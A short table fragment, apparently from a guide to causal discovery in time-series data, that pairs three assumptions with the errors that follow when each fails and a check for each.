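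| Causes act at least one time step before their effects | Drawing a delayed edge for a same-step effect | Measure more often, or use a method that allows same-step edges |
| The variables can change separately | Replacing a cause with its copy | Test on cases where the two disagree |
| The data are sufficient | Adding chance associations or missing weak causes | Retrain on separate samples and compare the graphs |
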